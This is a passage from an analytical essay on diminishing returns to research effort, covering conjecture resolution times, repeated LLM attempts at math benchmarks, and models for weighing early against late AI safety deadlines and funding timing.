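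Any solved problem also adds to a field's output. At 2,000 units, the researchers in the example have solved 94 of the 100 problems, but those solutions do not prevent a catastrophe if prevention depends on one of the other six. Cotton-Barratt excluded cases like this from his field law. When one discovery is worth far more than the rest, he recommended the model for a single problem, or possibly a hybrid of that model and the field law.

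AI safety may consist of many separate improvements, such as better tests, stronger containment and closer monitoring, each of which removes some of the risk even when others fail. In that case, a law for fields is relevant, and total risk reduction would be roughly logarithmic in effort if the harder improvements removed no more risk than the easier ones. Safety may instead depend on finding one reliable way to control systems more capable than people. Partial results may then prevent little harm, and the returns curve would describe the chance of finding that method in time. A mix of the two seems most plausible, because simple safeguards may be enough for weaker systems but fail for stronger ones.

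The number of published methods cannot show which description is right, because a field can publish papers steadily in either case. Measuring how much each result reduced the risk would provide more useful evidence, but nobody has a record of that for AI.

If safety behaves like a research field, its age also matters, because Wagner-Döbler's square-root law for young disciplines would give early deadlines a much smaller advantage than logarithmic returns do. The evidence for that law comes from two nineteenth-century sciences, which is enough to justify testing a β of 0.5 in a timing model but not enough to assume it.

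## How widely do the difficulties of single problems vary?

Under the log-uniform prior, a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Data on individual problems provide a partial check. When AI systems attempt the same problems thousands of times, some problems take thousands of times as many attempts as others. The number of years that mathematical conjectures stay open varies only about 20-fold, but nobody recorded how much work went into each one.

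### How long conjectures stay open

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, dated 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had proved or disproved 60, and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted had a constant resolution rate of 1% a year, so an open conjecture has the same chance of being resolved next year whatever its age. Under this model, the average wait is 100 years, and half of all conjectures are resolved within 69 years.

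A lognormal distribution with a median of 67 years fitted about as well as the constant rate, and there were too few data to choose between them. The middle 80% of waits run from 11 to 230 years under the constant rate and from 14 to 310 years under the lognormal, a 22-fold range in each case.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives a second estimate. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats the current age of each open conjecture as the minimum time it will take to resolve. A constant rate of about 0.6% a year, equivalent to a half-life of 117 years, again fitted closely. This list also came from Wikipedia, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give.

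A constant rate suggests that the conjectures do not differ much in difficulty. Suppose half had a 5% chance of being resolved each year and the other half had a 0.2% chance. Mathematicians would resolve most of the easy ones first, and the yearly rate among those still open would fall from 2.6% to about 0.2% within a century. The rate could stay constant despite such differences only if growing effort offset the rising average difficulty of the remaining conjectures.

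The data contain little information about very long waits. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so most conjectures are too recent to have had a long wait. They concluded that this growth largely hides the true distribution of waits.

A constant rate can easily mislead, as their forecast for the P versus NP problem shows. They put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%, which is what a 1% yearly rate gives for the whole 53 years since Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. But the problem was still open in 2012, and under a constant rate the years already spent do not affect the chance of a solution in later years, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only 11%.

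### From years to effort

Turning these waits into a returns curve requires an assumption about how much work each conjecture received. As in Bostrom's model, a constant yearly rate of resolution gives a constant chance per researcher-year if the work per year was steady, and a Pareto curve if cumulative effort grew exponentially. The curve's α is that yearly rate divided by the growth rate of effort.

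The table applies a 1% yearly rate to four assumptions about effort. The third column shows how many times more effort it takes to resolve 90% of the conjectures than to resolve 10%.

| Effort on each conjecture | Returns curve | Range from 10% to 90% resolved | Share in the likeliest tenfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount every year | Constant chance | 22-fold | 70% |
| Cumulative effort grows 2% a year | Pareto, α = 0.5 | 81-fold | 68% |
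| Cumulative effort grows 4% a year | Pareto, α = 0.25 | About 6,600-fold | 44% |
| Cumulative effort doubles every decade | Pareto, α = 0.14 | About 4 million-fold | 28% |

Only the last row passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test. Its returns are close to logarithmic, with a β of 1.14.

Hisano and Sornette's growth figures support the first row. They used world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the numbers of mathematicians and open conjectures both grow by about 2% a year, the effort per conjecture stays roughly level. But they thought population probably understates the growth in mathematicians, and famous conjectures may attract a growing share of the work. The same waits are therefore compatible with both a constant chance per researcher-year and nearly logarithmic returns.

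### Repeated attempts by AI systems

Effort is much easier to measure when a language model tries the same problem repeatedly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied data in which small Pythia models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

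If the attempts are independent, the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, as on the constant-chance curve. But the average failure rate over all problems falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the difference to the spread of difficulty, because a few very hard problems account for most of the failures that remain after many attempts.

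To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a model's chance of success per attempt is 1 in 10 on one problem, 1 in 100 on a second and 1 in 1,000 on a third.

| Attempts at each problem | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |

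On each problem, success goes from unlikely to almost certain over a short range of attempts. The average chance of success across problems rises almost logarithmically, by 32 percentage points between 10 and 100 attempts and 30 points between 100 and 1,000, because as success on one problem becomes almost certain, success on the next hardest starts to become likely. This growth ends when there are no harder problems left in the model, and after 10,000 attempts the average is above 99.9%.

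If someone picks one of the three problems at random, the first attempt has a 3.7% chance of success. After 100 failures, the problem is probably the hardest one, and the next attempt has a 0.4% chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law only if the difficulties of the hardest problems do too. Among these problems, each tenfold range of difficulty must contain a fixed fraction of the number in the next easier range. In the fits to the MATH data, that fraction was about 64% for the smallest model and 43% for the largest. If it were 100%, the distribution would be log-uniform.

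The fitted average success after k attempts is

F(k) = e^(−c/k^r),

where c and r are constants for each model. The fall-off exponent is then β = 1 + r(1 − c/k^r), so returns are exactly logarithmic when average success is 37%. The smallest model has 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and the largest has 12 billion.

| Attempts at each problem | Smallest model: average success | Smallest model: β | Largest model: average success | Largest model: β |
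|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.56 | 47% | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.79 | 73% | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 0.93 | 87% | 1.32 |

Both models attempted the same problems, so the different exponents come from how hard the problems were for each model. Most of them were still very hard for the smallest model after 10,000 attempts, and its returns fell more slowly than logarithmic returns throughout. The largest model had solved most of them by 1,000 attempts, and its returns were falling faster. The lognormal curve has the same pattern.

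The largest model's average success rate reaches 10% after about 5 attempts. On the fitted curve, it would reach 90% after about 20,000, slightly beyond the range of the data. That is a 4,000-fold increase in attempts, compared with 22-fold if every problem were equally hard. Difficulty can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude within a single set of problems.

Repeated sampling is a limited model of research, however, because each attempt starts from scratch, whereas researchers learn from their failures and change their approach. Even 10,000 attempts cannot reliably distinguish a problem with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt from an impossible one, so estimates of the hardest part of the distribution must rely on extrapolation.

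### Attempts at open problems

Unsolved problems are a closer match for research. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and Terence Tao wrote that they vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models for the research organisation Epoch AI, using 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős problems, chose them from 652 that were open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

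Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. The model had solved two of the 68 conjectures in the fixed-budget run, at a cost of roughly $20,000. Across all attempts, it solved five at a cost of over $220,000, which is two and a half times as many solutions for about eleven times the money.

These two totals are not enough to identify a returns curve, because many curves fit them. Under logarithmic returns, another elevenfold increase in spending would add three solutions, for a total of eight. A power curve with a β of about 0.6 fits the two totals equally well and predicts a total of 12 or 13. The number of solutions is also very small. Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10% on problems of this kind.

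The spending figures are not strictly comparable either. Epoch AI's software initially priced GPT-6 Astra's usage at a cheaper model's rates, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. The model disproved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the benchmark score because it was over the limit. Including the overspending, the run cost about $37,000. The later attempts varied in budget, set-up and number of tries per conjecture.

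The repeated attempts show large differences between problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in all ten of its attempts at each, and three others in four out of ten. It solved none of 56 of the remaining conjectures in 172 attempts, but two to five failures on a conjecture are too few to show whether its chance of success per attempt is 1 in 20 or 1 in a million.

Luck also affects how much it costs to solve a given problem. Six successful attempts at one conjecture cost between $47 and $271, and two at another cost $405 and $1,384. Cotton-Barratt's fixed threshold for difficulty leaves out this variation, although the variation is small compared with differences of several orders of magnitude.

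By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The increase from five to 17 cannot be added to the curve as a third point unless we know how much the new solutions and the failed attempts cost. If a better model produced the new solutions, the increase reflects a change in the problems' difficulty, measured in dollars, as well as any extra spending.

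### Which problems get into the data

The choice of problems can change the results more than the budget does. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used the same kind of computer-checked test on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. Language models solved 30% of them with $50 per attempt, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Bloom's list with $300. On a random subset of 100, the best model solved 44% with $200 per attempt. If the two scores were comparable, a fourfold budget would have added 14 percentage points, or 7 points per doubling. A box model covering about four orders of magnitude would give the same gain, but this is only a rough indication because the problems, and possibly the models, differed.

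Problems seem easier than they are when we look only at the solved ones. A 2010 *New Scientist* article, which prompted Hisano and Sornette's study, based its forecast on 18 solved problems. If 1% of open conjectures were solved each year and the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year, only a third of all conjectures would have been solved so far, after an average wait of 33 years. The average wait for all conjectures, including those still open, would be 100 years. Hisano and Sornette's sample fits this pattern, with 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones after they removed waits of less than 20 years.

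Lists of famous problems have the opposite bias: they make the spread look narrower than it is, because they lack data at both ends of the distribution. A conjecture that someone proves within a few years is less likely to become famous, and Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many that took from a few years to a few decades to prove. The hardest conjectures may stay open for centuries, so how long they will take is unknown.

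How long a problem has been open is also a poor measure of how much work it needs. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962, for $363, and Bloom called the proof surprisingly short. Tao noted that mathematicians had never seriously studied many of the easier Erdős problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A list of AI successes omits those failures, so it cannot show how hard the average open problem is.

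Benchmarks avoid that problem by fixing the list in advance, but people still choose what goes on it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that designers include a range of difficulties while avoiding problems that are too easy or too hard. An even spread in a benchmark may therefore reflect its design. Schaeffer and colleagues added that researchers may pay more attention to data that show a neat power law. Bloom's list is also biased because he chose only problems that were still open. He estimated that AI had already solved three to five problems of similar quality, and these were probably among the easier ones.

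Requiring a Lean proof adds difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of code to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet formalised. A benchmark result therefore reflects both the effort of finding a proof and the effort of translating it into Lean, and the translation can take much more effort than finding the proof.

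### Can this evidence be applied to AI alignment?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bergal thought that the time taken to resolve mathematical conjectures might help estimate how long theoretical problems in AI will take, to the extent that the two are similar. The comparison is most reasonable for alignment questions that researchers can state as theorems, and much weaker for whether a powerful AI system will behave safely in untested situations.

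In mathematics, a computer can reject an incorrect proof, and the search can continue. Alignment researchers may stop searching because they have accepted a method that looks successful but will later fail. More effort therefore also creates more chances to accept a false solution.

Suppose each attempt in the three-problem example also has a 1% chance of producing a false solution that looks correct, and researchers stop at the first apparent success. Their chance of ending with a true solution cannot exceed 91% on the easy problem, 50% on the medium one and 9% on the hard one, however many attempts they make. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts raises the average chance of a true solution by only 3 percentage points, from 47% to 50%, compared with 30 points when they can check every answer. At that stage, better ways of checking solutions would therefore help far more than additional attempts.

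Alignment researchers also have to decide what would count as a solution. Every conjecture in the Erdős benchmark already had a precise statement, so the effort needed to solve one does not include this work, which could be a large part of the difficulty of alignment. Adamczewski and Bloom noted that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research.

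## How does the curve change the balance between early and late deadlines?

Nobody has measured β for AI safety, so anyone choosing between early and late deadlines needs to know how much the choice depends on it. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report can be used to test this because it compares early and late deadlines in explicit models, with a number for every term. The report assumes logarithmic returns throughout, but its models also work with other curves.

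### The direct-work model

Cotton-Barratt considered an early scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and a late one, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out later arrivals because current work would probably matter less to them. The 20-year boundary was somewhat arbitrary, but he thought the best strategies might start to differ around that point. He treated safety in each scenario as a separate problem, so each unit of work goes toward one or the other.

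In his model of direct work, an extra unit has no effect on how much anyone else does. Its value depends on the probability p that the scenario occurs, the relevance n of work done now, and the total effort r that the problem will have received by its deadline. Under logarithmic returns the marginal chance is proportional to 1/r, so the value is proportional to pn/r. Dividing the early value by the late value gives

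early value / late value = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early).

The late scenario is on top in the last ratio because a larger total makes an extra unit less likely to matter. With the median estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected, the result is

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

The late scenario was between four and five times as likely as the early one, but an extra unit of work aimed at the early scenario was still about three times as valuable.

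The full model in his appendix includes another ratio for how widely each problem's possible difficulties range. He dropped it from the simple version because it is usually close to one.

When the amount of future work is uncertain, the model uses the expected value of 1/r, which can be very different from one divided by the expected value of r. Suppose the early total is equally likely to be 500 or 5,000 researcher-years, and the late total is 10,000. Dividing the late total by the average early total of 2,750 gives an effort ratio of 3.6. Averaging 1/r instead gives a ratio of 11, because an extra researcher-year matters ten times as much in the 500 case as in the 5,000 case.

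### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt questioned the assumption that work done now has no influence on later work, so his other model assumes a very strong influence. In that model, a field grows in proportion to the work already done on the problem, so adding 1% to that total keeps it 1% higher at every later date.

Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whatever the total is, so the date of the deadline drops out. What matters is how large an increase one unit of work makes today, which depends on the work done so far, h:

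early value / late value = (p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, work aimed at the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

This formula omits relevance. That is reasonable for recruiting and fundraising, since Ord thought flexible resources such as money and advocates were especially resistant to nearsightedness. It is less reasonable for research, because a study of the wrong kind of AI may attract fewer followers as well as being less useful. If the relevance ratio of 1.5 applies here too, the result is 0.99, a nearly even balance.

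Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He thought the growth model favoured the late scenario too much because it assumes that both fields keep growing exponentially until their deadlines. It also assumes that work on one problem never attracts work on the other. He called this unrealistic but didn't know which scenario it favoured. The geometric mean of the two results gives early work an advantage of a factor of about 1.5.

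### Where the estimates came from

The numbers came from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford University research centre that published the report. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion. Each of the other ratios had five estimates, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
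| Relevance of work done now, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Effort before 2015, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The researchers disagreed about the direction of some effects as well as their size. At least one thought AI was more likely to come early than late, and one thought work aimed at the early scenario would be less relevant rather than more. Combining the most extreme estimates gives a range of 0.12 to 153 for the direct-work model and 0.17 to 17 for the growth model.

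The direction of the direct-work result is more stable than that range suggests. With the probability ratio held at its median, 19 of the 25 pairs of relevance and effort estimates favour the early scenario. In the growth model, two of the five estimates of past effort favour it. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might change a definite preference for early-aimed work into a definite preference for late-aimed work. He suggested that people could improve the estimates fairly easily by sharing their reasons.

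The estimates are also out of date, because more than half of the early window, which closes in 2035, has passed. Someone who now considers arrival before 2035 as likely as arrival in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1, which raises the two results to 15 and 3. But the estimates of relevance and effort are outdated too, because the field has grown and researchers now have real systems to study. The 2015 medians are therefore more useful for testing the curve than for deciding what to work on today.

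### Changing only the curve

Cotton-Barratt did not calculate how much a different curve would change his conclusions. The calculations below, which are not in his report, apply other curves to his medians.

In the direct-work model, the marginal chance becomes proportional to r^(−β), so 10^β replaces the effort ratio of 10. In the growth model, a 1% increase applies to a total ten times as large by the late deadline, so it adds ten times as much work. Under logarithmic returns, each unit of that work is worth a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel. On other curves, a factor of 10^(β−1) remains.

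| β | Direct work: early value / late value | Growth: early value / late value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 33 | 6.6 |

The balance shifts towards the early scenario when β rises above 0.48 in the direct-work model and 1.18 in the growth model. Between those values, the advice depends on whether the work mainly solves problems or mainly attracts other people.

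Several estimates from research fields fall in that range. Drug approvals up to 2015 suggested a β of about 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.3 in the direct-work model and 0.26 in the growth model. Wagner-Döbler's data suggested a β of 0.5 for young disciplines, which makes direct work on the two scenarios almost equally valuable. Switching from the direct-work model to the growth model divides the ratio by five at every β, the same effect as lowering β by 0.7. Knowing how strongly work attracts other work therefore matters about as much as knowing the curve.

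The curve matters more when the two totals are further apart. The next table shows the direct-work model's results for each of the five effort estimates, with the other inputs at their medians.

| Total effort, late to early | Early value / late value at β = 0.5 | At β = 1 | β at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
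| 20 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 0.33 |

The person who estimated 1.4 could ignore the question of returns, because at that estimate work aimed at late deadlines is better on any plausible curve. For the others, the better choice depends on β and switches somewhere between 0.33 and 0.69.

All these figures assume that the problem is equally hard in both scenarios. Under logarithmic returns, this assumption makes no difference as long as the total effort in each scenario stays within the problem's bounds. If both bounds are ten times higher for the late problem, an extra unit of effort at any given total within them adds the same chance of success as before.

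On curves other than the logarithmic one, the relative difficulty of the early and late problems does matter. AI that arrives decades from now could be harder to control because it may be more capable or have an unfamiliar design. If the late problem is ten times as hard and receives ten times as much work, researchers are equally likely to solve either problem. An extra unit of work is then a tenth as large a share of the late total, so the early scenario has exactly a tenfold advantage from effort on every curve, and the direct-work result is 3.3 whatever β is. If better tools instead make the late problem ten times easier, the result at β = 0.5 falls from 1.04 to 0.33. A planner who is unsure about β therefore also has to consider whether waiting makes the problem easier or harder.

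### Why a hard problem favours late deadlines

If a planner's belief about difficulty is lognormal, β varies with effort, because returns fall off slowly when effort is well below the median difficulty and quickly when it is above. The next table assumes the same belief in both scenarios, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and keeps the late total at ten times the early total.

| Median difficulty relative to the early total | Chance of a solution by the early deadline | By the late deadline | Direct work: early value / late value | Growth: early value / late value |
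|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 84% | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (equal to the late total) | 16% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 100 times | 2% | 16% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2% | 0.27 | 0.05 |

An extra researcher-year always raises the early total by ten times as large a percentage as the late total, because the early total is one-tenth the size. But the extra year changes the outcome only if the difficulty lies just above the total. When the median difficulty is 100 times the early total, the difficulty is about 4.5 times as likely to lie within 1% of the late total as within 1% of the early one. This reduces the early deadline's tenfold advantage to a factor of 2.2, and multiplying by the ratios for probability and relevance gives 0.74.

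Someone who thinks the problem is very hard expects researchers to fail by the early deadline with or without the extra work. Success is at least plausible by the late deadline, so a little more work has a better chance of changing the outcome. The early and late scenarios are equally good targets for direct work when the median is about 49 times the early total, or five times the late one.

The point where the balance tips depends on how uncertain the planner is about the difficulty. If the standard deviation is 1.3 orders of magnitude, just wide enough to pass the 30% test, a median of 100 times the early total gives a ratio of 1.4 instead of 0.74, and the balance tips at a median of about 330 times the early total. But if a very confident planner thinks the difficulty is about equal to the late total, with a standard deviation of only a factor of two, work aimed at the late scenario is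 about 75 times as valuable as work aimed at the early one. Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude depends on wide uncertainty about the difficulty.

A long chain of research steps could also make the early scenario hopeless. If a solution needs 15 years of work that has to happen in sequence, adding researchers cannot produce it within ten. A curve based only on total effort leaves this possibility out. The few business examples of such chains Ord knew of took a couple of years at most.

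### How much work should move?

The 3.3-fold advantage of early-aimed work applies to one extra unit, and it shrinks as more people work on the early scenario. Under logarithmic returns, early-aimed work would keep some advantage until the early total had grown 3.3-fold, from a tenth to a third of the late total. The advantage therefore doesn't mean that all work should aim at the early scenario.

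The early total would need to grow by about 9% at β = 0.5, and 5.7-fold at β = 2, before the two kinds of work were equally valuable. A steeper curve changes the value of the next unit of early work much more than it changes the best division of work. Moving from β = 1 to β = 2 multiplies the advantage of the next unit by ten, but raises the best early total by only about 74%, because returns also diminish faster.

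Planners also need to know which scenario people already neglect. Cotton-Barratt considered this without a model and saw arguments both ways. People like concrete problems close at hand, which might draw them to early scenarios. They also dislike looking silly, which might put them off. Someone may be right to give early AI a 1% chance, but if AI doesn't come early, the chance will usually seem in hindsight to have been practically zero, and few people want to spend 20 years on work that will look like a waste. He thought the dislike of looking silly was probably the stronger tendency.

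He also saw a danger in overcorrecting. A large research effort aimed at early AI could make its members seem confident that AI is coming soon. If it doesn't come soon, they may find it harder to get attention for the late scenario, which was always more likely. He thought people could guard against this, and he favoured a portfolio of separate efforts over a single strategy meant to suit both scenarios.

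### A rule for any number of deadlines

The same assumptions lead to a rule that covers many possible deadlines and the date of the work as well as its aim. Work done at date t, with relevance n, adds n units to the total at every later deadline. If the deadline turns out to be T, the extra work raises the chance of success by n times the marginal chance at the total reached by then. If the deadline has already passed, it adds nothing. Weighting each deadline by its probability p(T) gives the value of the work:

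V(t) = n(t) × the sum, over all deadlines T after t, of p(T) × f(x_T),

where x_T is the cumulative effort by date T. If the work is more relevant to some deadlines than to others, n belongs inside the sum. With one early deadline, one late deadline and work that is relevant to only one of them, the rule reduces to the direct-work model.

The forecast of x_T strongly affects this balance. If total effort grows by 25% a year, it grows 9.3-fold in ten years. A deadline ten years later then counts 1/9.3 as much as an equally likely earlier one under logarithmic returns, about a third as much at β = 0.5, and the same under linear returns. Growth therefore acts like a discount rate on later deadlines, equal to 20% a year under logarithmic returns and about 11% a year at β = 0.5.

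Forethought estimated that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and labour for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At 10% growth and with logarithmic returns, a deadline counts 2.6 times as much as one ten years later. The 2015 estimates assumed slower growth of about 7% a year, since they put a tenfold difference in effort between the early and late windows, whose midpoints are 35 years apart.

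The next table applies the rule to four possible deadlines and a total that grows by 25% a year. It gives each deadline's share of the value of one researcher-year of work today, assuming the work is equally relevant to all four.

| Deadline | Probability, and share of value under linear returns | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 15% | 40% | 61% | 85% |
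| In 10 years | 25% | 38% | 33% | 15% |
| In 20 years | 35% | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| In 30 years | 25% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Under logarithmic returns, the least likely deadline accounts for most of the value. The two latest deadlines account for only about 5% of the total, although their combined probability is 60%. At β = 0.5, they account for about 22%.

The rule also shows how much more relevant later work must be to justify waiting. A researcher-year held back until just after the five-year deadline loses all its value for that deadline. To make up for the loss, the work must become 1.2 times as relevant under linear returns, 1.7 times at β = 0.5, 2.6 times under logarithmic returns and 6.5 times at β = 2.

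Waiting until just after the ten-year deadline requires much larger gains in relevance, of 4.6 times at β = 0.5 and 18 times under logarithmic returns. If ten years of waiting made the work exactly ten times as relevant, roughly in line with Ord's guess, waiting would be better for any β below about 0.8 and worse for any β above it, including under logarithmic returns, which are just past that threshold.

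### When growth slows

No field can grow by 25% a year indefinitely. Ord expected movement building to bring rapid growth until the people who are easiest to reach had joined, after which growth would level off. In the four-deadline example, growing by 25% a year for 30 years would multiply the total by about 800.

If the total starts at 1,000 researcher-years and grows by 25% a year for ten years, it reaches about 9,300, with roughly 1,900 added in the last year. If the field keeps adding 1,900 a year, the total is about 28,000 after 20 years and 47,000 after 30. Under logarithmic returns, the 20-year deadline then counts a third as much as the ten-year deadline, and the 30-year deadline counts a fifth as much. If the total had kept growing by 25% a year, those fractions would be 1/9.3 and 1/87.

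A field that levels off also weakens the case for early recruiting and other growth work aimed at late deadlines. In the example, a 1% increase today becomes about 93 extra researcher-years after ten years. If the field then reaches the same maximum size with or without that increase, the extra stays at 93 researcher-years while the total keeps rising. By year 20, it is only a third of 1% of the total. Slower growth also strengthens the case for direct work aimed at late deadlines, and both effects bring the two models closer together.

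### Work that helps under more than one deadline

Versatile work gains value from both scenarios. Under logarithmic returns, if a unit of late-aimed work is worth 1, a unit of early-aimed work is worth 3.3, and a unit fully relevant to both would be worth 4.3. Versatile work therefore beats early-aimed work if it keeps at least 77% of the relevance of specialised work in each scenario. At β = 0.5 it needs to keep only 51%, because the two scenarios are nearly equal in value and specialising in either gives up about half the total.

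This is a reason to doubt Cotton-Barratt's preference for separate efforts if β is well below 1, provided versatile work exists. Forethought pointed out that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Work aimed at long timelines helps less with short ones. For example, a programme that recruits school pupils may be excellent preparation for 2045, but it provides almost no researchers for a deadline two years away.

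### The value of success

Cotton-Barratt's models treat preventing a catastrophe as equally valuable in early and late scenarios. Forethought argued that this leaves out how well the future would go afterwards. In its two sets of rough estimates, the future after a successful transition is 1.3 or 1.5 times as valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 as it is if this happens by 2027. Forethought rated the 2027 scenario lower mainly because a sudden transition could leave a handful of people in control of nearly all the world's resources.

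The estimated value of the future does not keep rising with later dates. In both sets of estimates, it is lower with a 2045 date than with a 2035 one, by a factor of 1.6 or 1.9, mainly because authoritarian governments could have more influence by then. The two people who made the estimates said they might easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

If the value of success differs between deadlines, each deadline's term in the general rule needs an extra factor for the value of success at that date. If late success were 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable as early success, the direct-work result under logarithmic returns would fall from 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6, which still favours the early scenario. At β = 0.5, it would fall from 1.04 to between 0.7 and 0.8, which favours the late scenario.

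## When do models built on different curves say to spend?

A funder can save money for later, but a researcher who does nothing this year loses a year of work. Savings may grow and buy more research later, but they are useless if the deadline arrives before they are spent. The returns curve affects how much growth is worth waiting for.

### One budget and two dates

Suppose a funder has a budget of 1 to divide between two dates. Savings grow by half before the second date, but there is a 30% chance that the deadline falls before then. Nobody else works on the problem. If the funder spends a share s now, the total is s by an early deadline and s + 1.5(1 − s), or 1.5 − 0.5s, by a late one. The chance of success is

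0.3 F(s) + 0.7 F(1.5 − 0.5s).

Moving a small amount from the second date to the first raises the early total by that amount. It lowers the late total by half as much, because the funder gives up the growth. At the best split, the gain equals the loss:

0.3 f(s) = 0.35 f(1.5 − 0.5s),

where 0.35 is 0.7 × 0.5. If the marginal chance is proportional to x^(−β), the solution is

s = 1.5 / (0.5 + (7/6)^(1/β)).

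The best share to spend now is 81% at β = 0.5, 90% under logarithmic returns and 95% at β = 2. Under linear returns, the marginal chance is the same at every total, so the loss from spending now always exceeds the gain, and the funder should save everything.

| Chance of the early deadline | Linear | β = 0.5 | Logarithmic | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 57% |
| 20% | 0% | 33% | 60% | 78% |
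| 30% | 0% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once the chance of an early deadline exceeds one third, all four curves lead to the same recommendation. The recommendations differ most in how much to spend on an early deadline that is possible but unlikely.

With logarithmic returns, the best share to spend now is pG/(G − 1), up to 100%, where p is the probability of the early deadline and G is the factor by which savings grow. This share is never below p, so a funder who gives the early deadline a 30% chance should spend at least 30% now, however fast savings grow.

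A funder doesn't need to find the exact best share to spend now. Suppose the difficulty is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude from a hundredth of the budget to ten times the budget, and there is a 30% chance of the early deadline. Saving everything then gives a 51% chance of success, spending a tenth now gives 60%, and spending half gives 66%. Spending 90% or everything gives about 67%.

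The example also assumes that the funder starts from zero. If others have already spent nine times the budget and will spend no more, the whole budget raises the total by only about a tenth. Spending it barely changes the marginal chance, so even under logarithmic returns the funder should save everything. But if the others' total will double by the second date, the funder should spend everything now under logarithmic returns. A small funder's decision therefore depends largely on what others will do.

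### When the difficulty is known

If the funder knows the difficulty, how much they should spend now depends on which deadlines they can meet. With a difficulty of 0.8, they should spend at least 80% now, which guarantees success under both deadlines. With a difficulty of 1.2, they cannot meet the early deadline even by spending everything, so they should spend no more than 60% now. Spending more would leave too little growth to reach 1.2 by the late deadline.

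A funder may be unsure which difficulty is right. Spending 80% early succeeds only if the difficulty is 0.8, whereas spending 60% or less succeeds with either difficulty if the deadline is late, which has a 70% chance. Spending 80% early is therefore better only if the difficulty is more than 70% likely to be 0.8.

The lower bound of the box model can have the same effect. The 90% answer for logarithmic returns depends on some success being possible well below a total of 1. If the lowest possible difficulty is more than about 0.39, too little of the range can be reached by the early deadline, and the funder does better by saving everything.

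### A problem without a deadline

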